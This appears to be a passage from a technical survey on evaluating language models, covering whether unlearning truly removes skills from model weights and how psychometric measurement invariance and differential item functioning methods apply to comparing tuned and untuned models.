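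Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the model on most of the facts and tested it on the rest, much as Zheng and colleagues did with biographies. For knowledge from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on the held-out facts after every unlearning method that left its other abilities largely intact.

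That 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it gives some credit for guessing. If the original model got 70% of four-option questions right, a model that only guessed would still show a "recovery" of about 36%, but 88% is far too high for guessing to explain. R_k avoids most of this problem by subtracting the score before retraining. Deeb and Roger also warn that facts taught in extra fine-tuning can be harder to recover than facts from pretraining, so experiments with invented facts may make removal look more durable than it is.

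Skills can't easily be split into independent pieces. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove Perl programming from Qwen3-8B while keeping its Python and Bash. Five edits to a single layer passed all their checks for damage to other abilities, but all five edited models regained at least half of their lost Perl performance from eight training examples. Some Perl had probably survived, but knowing Python and Bash may also have helped the models relearn it, just as it helps a programmer learn Perl. The ideal comparison would be a model that knows Python and Bash but has never seen Perl.

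### A control that never had the skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built this kind of control by training small models from scratch. They trained one on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs on both Korean and English text. Judging only by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean.

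They next trained both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and had learned only by imitating the oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. All three models knew English, so knowing English can't explain the difference. The formerly bilingual model must have kept something from its earlier Korean training. The same pattern appeared when they tried to remove multiplication and division, and the models kept addition and subtraction.

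This study is the clearest support for recovery tests, because the researchers knew which models had once had the skill. It also shows why matching the outputs of a model that never had the skill does not prove that the skill is gone. The main limitation is that the language models were small, at 100 million parameters. Building an oracle for a large commercial model would mean repeating its pretraining without the skill.

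An oracle also makes slow relearning easier to interpret. If a model relearns more slowly than the oracle, something is interfering with its training.

### Is slow recovery evidence of erasure?

Slow recovery is weak evidence that a skill is lost unless there is an oracle or a similar control. Deeb and Roger make this objection to using relearning time as a measure, and add that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower or more difficult. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this delay a goal in its work on image classifiers. A model trained to resist relearning may still have the skill.

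*UNO* (2025) studied image generators that had unlearned a category of images, and compared them with an oracle, a model that had never seen the category. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less of the category in 50 updates than the oracle learned. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this, because the oracle lacked it too. On a dataset of faces, however, every unlearned model regained more than the oracle learned. The speed of recovery evidently depends on the data as well as on what the weights have kept.

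Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can rise and then fall during retraining, so a single test may miss the peak. They therefore train on each dataset for the same number of updates, test the model at every step and report the highest score. This is fairer than comparing one pass over a long dataset with one pass over a short one, although taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result a little. The oracle or other control should be trained and scored the same way.

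Rounding can also make a recoverable skill look permanently lost. Developers usually release models with weights stored at lower precision than in training, and rounding to that precision erases very small weight changes. Proud and Fram found that about 82% of the Perl performance regained through their gentlest retraining disappeared when they evaluated the model at the lower precision. With larger updates, almost all of the regained performance remained.

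A failed recovery test means little unless the evaluator shows that it could have succeeded. Proud and Fram skipped the test for one editing method because the same retraining had failed to undo even a standard method used for comparison. For another method, they checked whether the edited model could still learn. It learned five of eight newly invented facts, compared with six for the original model, so a general inability to learn did not explain its poor recovery. But some models edited at random places also resisted recovery, so Proud and Fram could not attribute the resistance to the careful choice of what to edit.

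### When an absence lasts

So far, missing skills have been most resistant to fine-tuning in models that never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them what the filter had removed, whereas Sheikh's drilled models needed five steps to recover the missing skill. The subjects and models differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

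Starting again with new weights can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a fresh network to imitate it. The fresh network learned the wanted behaviour and was much slower to relearn the unwanted skill, in some cases nearly as slow as the oracle. A variant that uses less compute adds noise to the old weights instead of replacing them. At its strongest setting, it matched the oracle's resistance with 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) offers similar evidence from 12 unlearning methods, which it tested by trying to restore the removed information inside the network without retraining. Most methods had only suppressed the information, but a method that resets whole layers left nothing that the test could restore.

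Edits that keep most of the old weights have a worse record, though they are improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning, which is sensible because a model that starts lower has more to regain. On both datasets in that comparison, models unlearned with the paper's proposed technique were less accurate after retraining. Proud and Fram set a stricter standard in November 2026, requiring an edit to a finished model to survive retraining and rephrased questions without harming neighbouring skills. None of the methods they tested met it. Where they failed to recover a skill, they claim only that it stayed hidden within the training budgets and question formats they tried.

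## Measurement invariance: when two scores mean the same thing

A recovery test requires access to a model's weights, but an evaluator often has only the graded answers that an untuned and a tuned model gave to the same questions. Psychometricians, who study psychological and educational measurement, have long dealt with a similar situation. Before they compare two groups' scores on a test, they check that the test works the same way in both groups, a property they call measurement invariance. Without it, a gap between the groups' scores may come from the test rather than a difference in ability.

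### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The check starts from a formula that links ability to answers. An examinee's latent ability, written θ (theta), is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that is supposed to explain which items the examinee gets right. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted several such formulas to the answers of about 100 language models. The two-parameter version is

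P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The difficulty b is the ability at which an examinee has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The Rasch model, which Polo and colleagues used for prompts, is the special case in which a is 1 for every item.

| Chance of success on an invented item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
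| Ordinary item (a = 1, b = 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Harder item (a = 1, b = 1) | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| More discriminating item (a = 2, b = 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Raising an item's difficulty, b, lowers every examinee's chance of answering correctly. Raising its discrimination, a, lowers that chance for weak examinees and increases it for strong ones, so the item separates them better.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and if tuning made every item equally harder, the answers would look exactly as if the model had lost ability. A parser that rejects answers throughout the test also lowers the estimate of θ.

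### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, where Meredith credits it to Mellenbergh. Let x be an examinee's answers, w the latent ability and v the group. The test is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all possible values of the three, where F is a probability distribution. In words, examinees of equal ability have the same chances of each response, whatever group they belong to. Once we know an examinee's ability, the group tells us nothing more about the answers. If a tuned and an untuned model both have an arithmetic ability of 0.5, they must have the same chance of solving each problem. Tuned models may still have lower ability on average.

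Meredith expected the groups to be defined by things like race, sex or age, but says the exact grouping variable doesn't matter. The groups can therefore be tuned and untuned models, or two prompt formats. Invariance between broad groups may not hold for narrower ones. Meredith's example is a test that works equally well for men and women, but not when each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a benchmark could work for tuned models in general but fail for those tuned on one hospital's records.

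Meredith analyzed the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. Some tests showed a difference between the sexes that the shared abilities could not explain. Meredith attributed the difference on a test of general information to the men's better education. More generally, Meredith argued that bias probably comes from other latent variables unrelated to what the test's designers wanted to measure. In a benchmark, the habit of following an output format is an obvious candidate.

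### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps. The steps come from factor analysis, which treats the score on item i as a straight line plus noise:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the latent ability, the loading λᵢ is how fast the score rises with ability, the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both this approach and item response models to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. The loading corresponds roughly to discrimination in an item response model. The intercept corresponds to difficulty with the sign reversed, since harder items have lower intercepts.

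Suppose a large set of models takes an arithmetic test before and after tuning. Each level adds a condition to the one above it.

| Level | What must be equal before and after tuning | What an evaluator may then compare | How tuning could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of latent abilities, and which items measure each | No scores yet | Word problems start to measure format-following as well as arithmetic |
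| Metric | Loadings (discrimination) | Correlations between abilities | Tuned models guess on some items, so success there no longer tracks arithmetic |
| Scalar | Intercepts (difficulty) | Average ability | Items with an unusual answer format become harder for models of the same ability |
| Strict | Amount of noise | Individual scores, with equal precision | Tuned models become more erratic on some items |

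If configural invariance fails, the items measure different things in the two groups, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, rules out comparing the groups' scores at all. Metric invariance is enough to test whether models that are good at arithmetic still tend to be good at programming after tuning. Testing whether tuning made them worse at arithmetic requires scalar invariance, which *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* describes as the minimum for comparing averages.

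In a small example, ten items all have a = 1 and b = 0, and a group of models with θ = 0 scores 50% on them. Tuning doesn't affect the models' arithmetic but changes how they write fractions, which raises the difficulty of three items to 1.5. The chance of success on those three falls to 18%, which lowers the average score to about 40%. An evaluator who assumed that the difficulties were unchanged would conclude that ability had dropped by 0.39. Metric invariance holds because discrimination is unchanged, but it does not prevent this mistake.

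The average score can stay the same even when metric invariance fails. If the discrimination of an item with difficulty b = 0 drops from a = 2 to a = 0.5, a strong model (θ = 1) falls from 88% to 62% on it, while a weak one (θ = −1) rises from 12% to 38%. With equal numbers of each, the average stays at 50%. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding such items, also notes that an item with no uniform shift between groups may still differ in discrimination.

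Strict invariance matters little for items scored right or wrong, because the chance of success p also fixes the variance, p(1 − p). It matters more for essays or programs marked on a scale. Meredith argues that fair selection requires it, since unequal noise gives equally qualified applicants different chances of getting in. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 20 tuned models faces a similar problem if some have noisier scores, because a noisier score is more likely to be the highest by luck.

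To test each level, the researcher fits the factor model with and without the extra equality constraints and compares how well the two versions fit. The cut-offs for an acceptable difference are conventions. *AI adoption and student success among EFL learners*, for instance, allows a standard fit index to fall by up to 0.01. Passing the test means that the researcher found no large violation, which doesn't show that the parameters are equal.

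### Reliable scores and equal averages

A test can be reliable, meaning it gives nearly the same result when repeated, without being invariant. For example, the strict pattern in Singh's audit consistently gives a low score to a model that writes dollar signs and a high score to an equally good model that omits them.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measure the two properties separately for models that grade texts. They change the judge's prompt slightly, with typos, line breaks or synonyms. Each version of the prompt gets its own discrimination and its own thresholds between marks, while each text keeps a single latent quality. They define reliability as

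ρ = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average error variance)

so that a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects real differences between texts. A second statistic tracks how much the spread of quality among texts with the same mark varies from one prompt to another. A judge with acceptable reliability can do badly on this one, which points to sensitivity to the prompt.

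Equal averages are poor evidence of invariance too. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, some items are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages 3 if there are equally many of each. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model can match them without having anything like a personality. Unequal averages don't show that invariance has failed either, because if tuning damages a model's arithmetic ability, an invariant test should show a gap.

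### PrismEval: prompts as groups

A text's quality does not depend on the prompt the judge receives, but when the language model is the examinee, it is less clear that the thing being measured stays the same, since some prompts help the model perform better than others. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, studies this case with a framework called PrismEval, which treats each prompt configuration as a group, as an exam board might treat each country. The data come from *DOVE*, in which Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied features such as instruction wording, the symbols that label the options and the delimiters between them.

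PrismEval uses a random item-effect model. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF*, developed a closely related one for people who belong to several demographic groups at once, and its equations show how the approach works. With prompts in place of demographics, the chance that a model succeeds on item j under configuration s is

P(correct) = σ(aⱼθ + dⱼₛ)

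dⱼₛ = dⱼ + (main effects of the format choices in s) + uⱼₛ

where dⱼₛ is how easy the item is under that configuration. The last term, uⱼₛ, is a random remainder with mean zero, and it captures whatever the choices do in combination. Suppose that replacing letters with numbers lowers an item's easiness by 0.3, and reversing the options lowers it by 0.2. The main effects predict a drop of 0.5 when an evaluator does both. If the drop is really 1.1, the remainder is −0.6.

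The random term keeps the number of parameters manageable. A separate shift for each of 100 items under each of 6,005 configurations would require 600,500 parameters. A random-effect model instead estimates how widely each item's remainders spread. Ren and colleagues add a penalty that shrinks this spread to zero for items that show little sign of it, which leaves the few items that behave oddly. PrismEval also uses a penalty, and its algorithm replaces an intractable calculation with a faster approximation.

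According to the dissertation, a prompt can alter both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model. For example, separating options with commas might make an item harder only if its options contain commas, while an instruction to reason first might help on the whole test. Analyses of human groups also allow for differences in both ability and item difficulty, but in this case the same model belongs to every group and may have a different θ in each. Under the definitions used here, such a change in θ is an effect of elicitation, because the weights haven't changed. Separating it from a change in difficulty requires an extra assumption, such as that the prompt doesn't affect certain anchor items.

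In the dissertation, the researcher applied PrismEval to the answers of five open-weight models and reported that scores depended strongly on the prompt. Some models were systematically more sensitive to prompts than others. A small set of tasks had their own shifts in difficulty, which the researcher attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

If any two models can differ in their sensitivity to the prompt, so can a model and its tuned version, and then a single prompt is not an invariant test of the pair. However, five models are too few to show what makes a model sensitive.

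The small number of odd tasks is compatible with Parupudi's result that 85% of correct answers turned wrong under at least one other configuration. Parupudi's count includes every kind of change, even a random slip, whereas PrismEval's third finding concerns only what remains after the general effects of the prompt. If this pattern holds for other benchmarks, evaluators could rewrite a few ambiguous questions and predict the rest fairly well from the format. They would need many prompts to find out, because in simulations the method recovered the correct parameters only with enough configurations.

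### The dispute over human tests

Some researchers use invariance mainly as an argument against borrowing from psychology. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues want evaluators to stop giving human tests to AI models and to develop tests for AI instead. Their example is a questionnaire item about being inventive, which should measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained only about 6%.

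This example is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model are not comparable to 470 people. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times without remembering it, the answers would vary mostly through noise, and we would not expect that variation to resemble the differences between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because the answers to them never varied.

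Other evidence makes up for this. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, created more variation by giving models a range of personas, and still did not find the five separate personality factors that appear in human answers. The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. In a broader comparison, reported in *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues treated 56 models as separate examinees. Scores on ordinary and reversed items should correlate negatively, and in people they did (−0.69 to −0.82), but in the models the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. The questionnaires evidently measured something different in the models than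 in people.

Not every failed test of invariance is this serious. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely test for invariance and that violations are frequent. *GYROval* also describes a dispute among cross-cultural researchers, some of whom consider strict invariance too demanding. If evaluators rejected every test that failed at some level, they would also have to reject many human comparisons. A correlation with the wrong sign is a much worse failure than a few unequal intercepts.

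Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, seem to take the opposite side, proposing psychometrics as a foundation for evaluating AI. They want evaluators to measure constructs, the underlying abilities that explain performance on many tasks, in order to predict how a system will do on untested tasks. But they too warn against simply reusing human tests. For example, quick processing is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models are usually faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

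Both papers therefore favour new tests and psychometric methods. They differ more on whether there is anything suitable to measure. Wang and colleagues assume that fairly few constructs can explain what an AI system does, and cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Sühr and colleagues respond to such evidence by arguing that benchmarks may correlate only because bigger models with more training data do better on everything. A factor that fits the scores would then not necessarily be an ability. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, take a more modest approach and look for individual test items that work differently for people and chatbots.

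### When every examinee is a model

A comparison between tuned and untuned models avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't assume that arithmetic ability in a model resembles arithmetic ability in a person. Meredith's definition still applies, and invariance can still fail. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so in an average over all questions, a one-point gain in law counts almost six times as much as a one-point gain in chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law could therefore raise its total without making it more capable in general. They conclude that evaluators can't assume invariance between models with different fine-tuning. Their argument is convincing if the score is supposed to measure general ability, but the law questions might still be a fair measure of legal knowledge in both models, which is a good reason to report subjects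 separately.

The methods carry over less easily than the definition, because they need many examinees. A model and its tuned version count as only two examinees, even if each is sampled 100 times. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of these descend from a few base models, so they are far from independent. Even in a large pool, if the models differ mainly in size, θ will mostly reflect size, and the estimated difficulties may tell us little about how the items respond to tuning. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of related problems, including having too few models for the number of items.

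Dhar and colleagues gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages and fitted the two-parameter model separately in each language. They measured how well the item rankings agreed across languages, using a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and would be about 0.09 here for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between languages.

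Even the result for difficulty falls well short of scalar invariance, which requires equal values and not just similar rankings. The low agreement on discrimination suggests that metric invariance fails too. It also affected the use of the formulas to shorten a benchmark by keeping only the most informative half of the items. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a half chosen by difficulty alone reproduced the full test's ranking of models held out from the fitting (a median rank correlation of 1.00), but the correlation fell to 0.83 when the choice also took discrimination into account. Translation is a bigger change than many kinds of fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how much tuning would disturb a test. They do suggest checking discrimination before using item parameters from one set of models to interpret the scores of another.

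Evaluators can find out why a model's score changed more easily than psychologists can with a person's. A person who retakes a test may remember it, but a model can start afresh each time. The evaluator can also change just the answer format, the order of the options or the training data, whereas a psychologist cannot remove a single habit from a person to see how the score changes. If three fraction problems have become harder for a model since fine-tuning, the evaluator can ask for decimals instead and see whether the extra difficulty disappears.

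## Differential item functioning: finding items that changed more than ability did

Before trying decimals in place of fractions, an evaluator has to discover that the fraction problems became harder than results on the rest of the test would predict. Comparing scores on each problem before and after tuning isn't enough, because a model that has become worse at arithmetic in general will also do worse on fractions.

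An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when examinees of equal latent ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. DIF is a violation of measurement invariance in a single item. By convention, the group that may be at a disadvantage is called the focal group, and it is compared against a reference group. Here, tuned models can be the focal group and untuned models the reference group.

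DIF is uniform if one group has the same kind of advantage at every level of ability, for example when an item's difficulty b differs between the groups. It is non-uniform if the advantage depends on ability, for example when the discrimination a differs.

### Ability gaps, DIF and unfairness

*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, which is a plain difference between two groups' results. A general loss of arithmetic ability causes impact but no DIF.

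Zeinfeld and colleagues compared the answers of 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test with those of six chatbots, each of which took the test 20 times. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. But the chatbots were 50 points ahead on question 17 (98% to 48%) and 42 points behind on question 22 (24% to 66%). A five-point difference in overall ability can't explain both gaps, so at least one of these questions almost certainly works differently for chatbots than for students.

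An item with DIF can still be fair. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) gives the example of a mathematics problem with an English description, which may be harder for people whose first language isn't English. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) explains that such an item measures a second attribute. If that attribute is part of what the test is meant to measure, the item can stay, and otherwise the test's developers should remove it. DIF statistics can identify the item, but people have to decide what the test is for. Suppose tuned models fail fraction problems because they write 0.75 where the answer key has 3/4. This difference in format is irrelevant to a test of arithmetic but may be a fair reason to lose marks on a test of following instructions.

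### The Mantel–Haenszel test on an invented item

The most common way to look for DIF comes from medical statistics. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. The researcher sorts examinees into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and then compares the two groups within each band.

In this invented example, 60 untuned and 60 tuned models answer a fraction problem, with 20 of each in every band.

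| Ability band | Untuned: right (A) | Untuned: wrong (B) | Tuned: right (C) | Tuned: wrong (D) | A × D / 40 | B × C / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| High | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 36 | 24 | 23 | 37 | 10.3 | 3.8 |

The test compares odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low band, the odds are 8/12 for untuned models and 4/16 for tuned ones, so the untuned models' odds are 2.67 times as high. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the bands into one common odds ratio:

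α = Σ (AⱼDⱼ / Tⱼ) / Σ (BⱼCⱼ / Tⱼ) = 10.3 / 3.8 ≈ 2.71

where Tⱼ is the number of models in band j, here 40. A value of 1 would mean that matched models from the two groups do equally well.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, converts this ratio to its own difficulty scale, called delta:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(2.71) ≈ −2.34

A negative delta means that the item is harder for the focal group. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm equals the difference in difficulty between the groups, so this problem is about one unit harder for tuned models. If an untuned model had a 50% chance of solving it, a tuned model of the same ability would have a 27% chance.

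The direction is easy to get wrong because an odds ratio above 1 means an item favours the reference group, while a delta above 0 means it favours the focal group. Zeinfeld and colleagues' table of Mantel–Haenszel results lists question 22 as favouring chatbots, even though the chatbots did far worse on it and the paper's other method found the opposite. The column labels are probably swapped.

Dorans and Holland report that ETS uses Mantel–Haenszel to detect DIF but describes its size with a second procedure, standardization, which finds the percentage-point difference in each band and averages across bands. In the example, tuned models trail by 20, 25 and 20 points, an average of about 22, which most people will find easier to understand than a delta of −2.34.

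### Negligible, medium and large

ETS sorts items into three classes, using both the size of delta and a test of statistical significance at the 5% level. Henninger and colleagues give the rules:

| Class | Rule | Focal group's chance at the size threshold, if a matched reference model has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta is no more than 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 | 39.5% at a delta of −1 |
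| B, medium | Neither A nor C | – |
| C, large | Delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly more than 1 | 34.6% at a delta of −1.5 |

The invented item has a delta of 2.34, with a standard error of about 0.95. The delta is about 2.5 standard errors from 0, so the item isn't in class A. The delta is also well over the size threshold for class C, but it is only 1.4 standard errors beyond 1, and a gap that large could be chance (p ≈ 0.08). The item is therefore in class B. With the same percentages but 27 models in each cell of the design instead of 20, it would be in class C.

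Class B describes this item poorly, because the best estimate is a large effect and the label only reflects how few models there are. Cichrová and colleagues give a version of the classes based on effect size alone, which would put the item in class C. The significance rule keeps researchers from treating chance differences in small samples as large DIF, but it also misses real cases. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for class C often has a low detection rate even when samples are large. For evaluators of language models, it seems better to report delta with its 95% confidence interval, here about −4.2 to −0.5, than to rely on the class letter.

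Exam boards usually have more data than is available for comparing models. *Beyond the Score*, on certification exams for doctors, gives a recommended minimum of 200 people per group. The invented example has 60 models, and real comparisons often have fewer.

A long test creates the opposite problem, which is false alarms. If an evaluator tests 400 items at the 5% level and none of them has DIF, about 20 will still look significant. Requiring a minimum size removes some of these, but in small samples chance alone can produce a large delta. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore ran a placebo check in which they replaced the chatbots' answers with those of randomly chosen students, repeated the analysis 50 times, and recorded which items it flagged. Since both groups now consisted of students, any flag was a false alarm. An evaluator could do the same by randomly labeling half of the untuned models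 as tuned.

### Effects that cancel out

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose that on another problem, untuned models get 4, 10 and 16 right in the three bands, while tuned models get 8, 10 and 12. Tuning has helped the weak models and hurt the strong ones. Both sums in the formula are 6.9, so the common odds ratio is 1 and delta is 0.

The problem shows up in the separate odds ratios, which rise from 0.375 in the low band to 2.67 in the high one. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) adds a test for this kind of trend and bases the decision on both tests together. In simulations, the combination had a good detection rate without too many false alarms.

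Logistic regression can handle both kinds of DIF in one formula:

ln(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

θ is an estimate of ability, and G is 0 for an untuned model and 1 for a tuned one. The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF, and β₃ measures how the gap between the groups changes with ability. To test either coefficient, the researcher fits the formula with and without its term and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would. If we code the three bands as −1, 0 and 1, the fraction problem has a β₂ of about −1 and a β₃ close to 0, while the second problem has a β₂ of 0 and a β₃ of about −1.

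Logistic regression can also use each examinee's exact score, whereas a broad band may contain models of quite different ability. If the tuned models tend to be near the bottom of each band, they will do worse than their supposed matches on every item, even if no item has DIF. However, logistic regression assumes a particular shape for the curve, which matching on three bands does not.

The choice of method can change the results considerably. On the chemistry test, Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged 17 of the 22 questions with Mantel–Haenszel and 10 with logistic regression, which flagged a question only if the group terms improved the fit by a large amount. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with known amounts of DIF and found that the usual cut-offs for a closely related measure of fit classed even moderate effects as negligible. The 10 flags may therefore be too few, though the 17 are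 not necessarily all right.

### Matching, anchors and purification

All these methods match examinees of equal ability, but the evaluator has to estimate that ability from the same test. Items with DIF distort the total score and therefore the matching.

In the ten-item test from the discussion of invariance, tuning made three fraction problems 1.5 units harder, so tuned models with an ability of 0 got the same average score as untuned ones at −0.39. Matching on the total score would therefore compare tuned models with weaker untuned ones. The three fraction problems would appear only about 1.1 units harder, and the other seven, which had not changed, would appear 0.39 units easier. That is about +0.9 on the delta scale, just short of class B.

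The remedy is to match only on anchor items, which the evaluator assumes to be free of DIF. In the example, the seven unchanged problems would be ideal anchors. Nobody knows in advance which items those are, so researchers often look for them by purification. They match on the total score and flag items with DIF, then compute a new score without the flagged items and test every item again. In the iterative version, they repeat this until two rounds flag the same items or they reach a set number of rounds. Here, the first round would remove the three fraction problems, and the second would flag none of the other seven.

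Henninger and colleagues firmly recommend purification. Zwick's review found that it helps when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can lower detection rates when the DIF is balanced, and recommends it when the researcher doesn't know which to expect. If tuning has introduced a habit that makes some items harder and none easier, the DIF will run in one direction, so purification should help.

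Purification can also pick the wrong items, because it treats whatever most items do as normal. Suppose tuning had made eight of the ten problems 1.5 units harder. If the evaluator matched on total score, those eight would look only slightly harder (a delta of about −0.9), while the two unchanged ones would look much easier (+2.6). The procedure would remove the two good items and keep the eight damaged ones as anchors. The evaluator would then conclude that arithmetic ability had fallen and that two problems had become easier. If all ten had become harder by the same amount, no item would show DIF at all. A DIF analysis therefore finds items that changed more than the rest, but it can't show that the rest stayed the same. The evaluator needs some other reason to trust the anchors, such as knowing that their answer format can't have caused trouble.

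Dhar and colleagues compared translated questions with the English originals. For each language, their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and they tested the rest for a shift in difficulty. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had significant DIF. With that many unstable items, total scores would have been a poor basis for matching. Their choice of anchors is sensible but somewhat circular, because they judged stability from the same answers they then used in the test. With these anchors, the test also can't detect a change that made every item harder in a particular language.

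Two smaller choices also affect the matching. In the usual Mantel–Haenszel procedure, the item under study always counts towards the matching score, even if an earlier round flagged it. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead left it out, so that an item couldn't influence its own comparison. They also excluded students whose scores were in a range no chatbot reached. Matching requires the two groups' scores to overlap, so if tuning lowers scores so much that no untuned model does equally badly, the data can't separate DIF from lost ability.

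### HarmBench: 13 flagged items or one

Even perfect anchors don't help much if the test measures several abilities and the evaluator matches on only one. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing, so the "ability" here is the tendency to refuse. They analyzed 81 models' results on 398 items, scored by two language-model judges.

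They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, using three ability bands. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each set. They flagged an item only if its statistic in the real results was higher than 95% of these maximums.

They first matched the models on one overall score, then separately within three types of item: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. As a further check, they divided the items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

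| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| A score for each of three item types | 1 | 2 |
| A score for each of seven subjects | 2 | 5 |

A mixed test can produce flags even if nothing is wrong with its items. In an invented example, half of a test is arithmetic and half is law, and a model gets 60% of the arithmetic and 40% of the law questions right. Tuning on legal texts raises its law score to 60% and leaves its arithmetic score unchanged, so its total goes from 50% to 60%. An untuned model with a total of 60% might get 70% in arithmetic and 50% in law. If the evaluator matches on the total, the tuned model looks worse at arithmetic than its match, with 60% against 70%. In a large group of such models, the arithmetic items would have a delta of about −1.04, enough for class B. Tuning would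 appear to have made arithmetic harder, although the model's arithmetic ability did not change. Matching on the arithmetic score alone would remove the effect.

Models with nearly equal total scores can differ in which kinds of questions they answer correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models that were only seven correct answers apart on 5,761 BBH questions. One was better at ordering adjectives, and the other was better at a set of logic puzzles.

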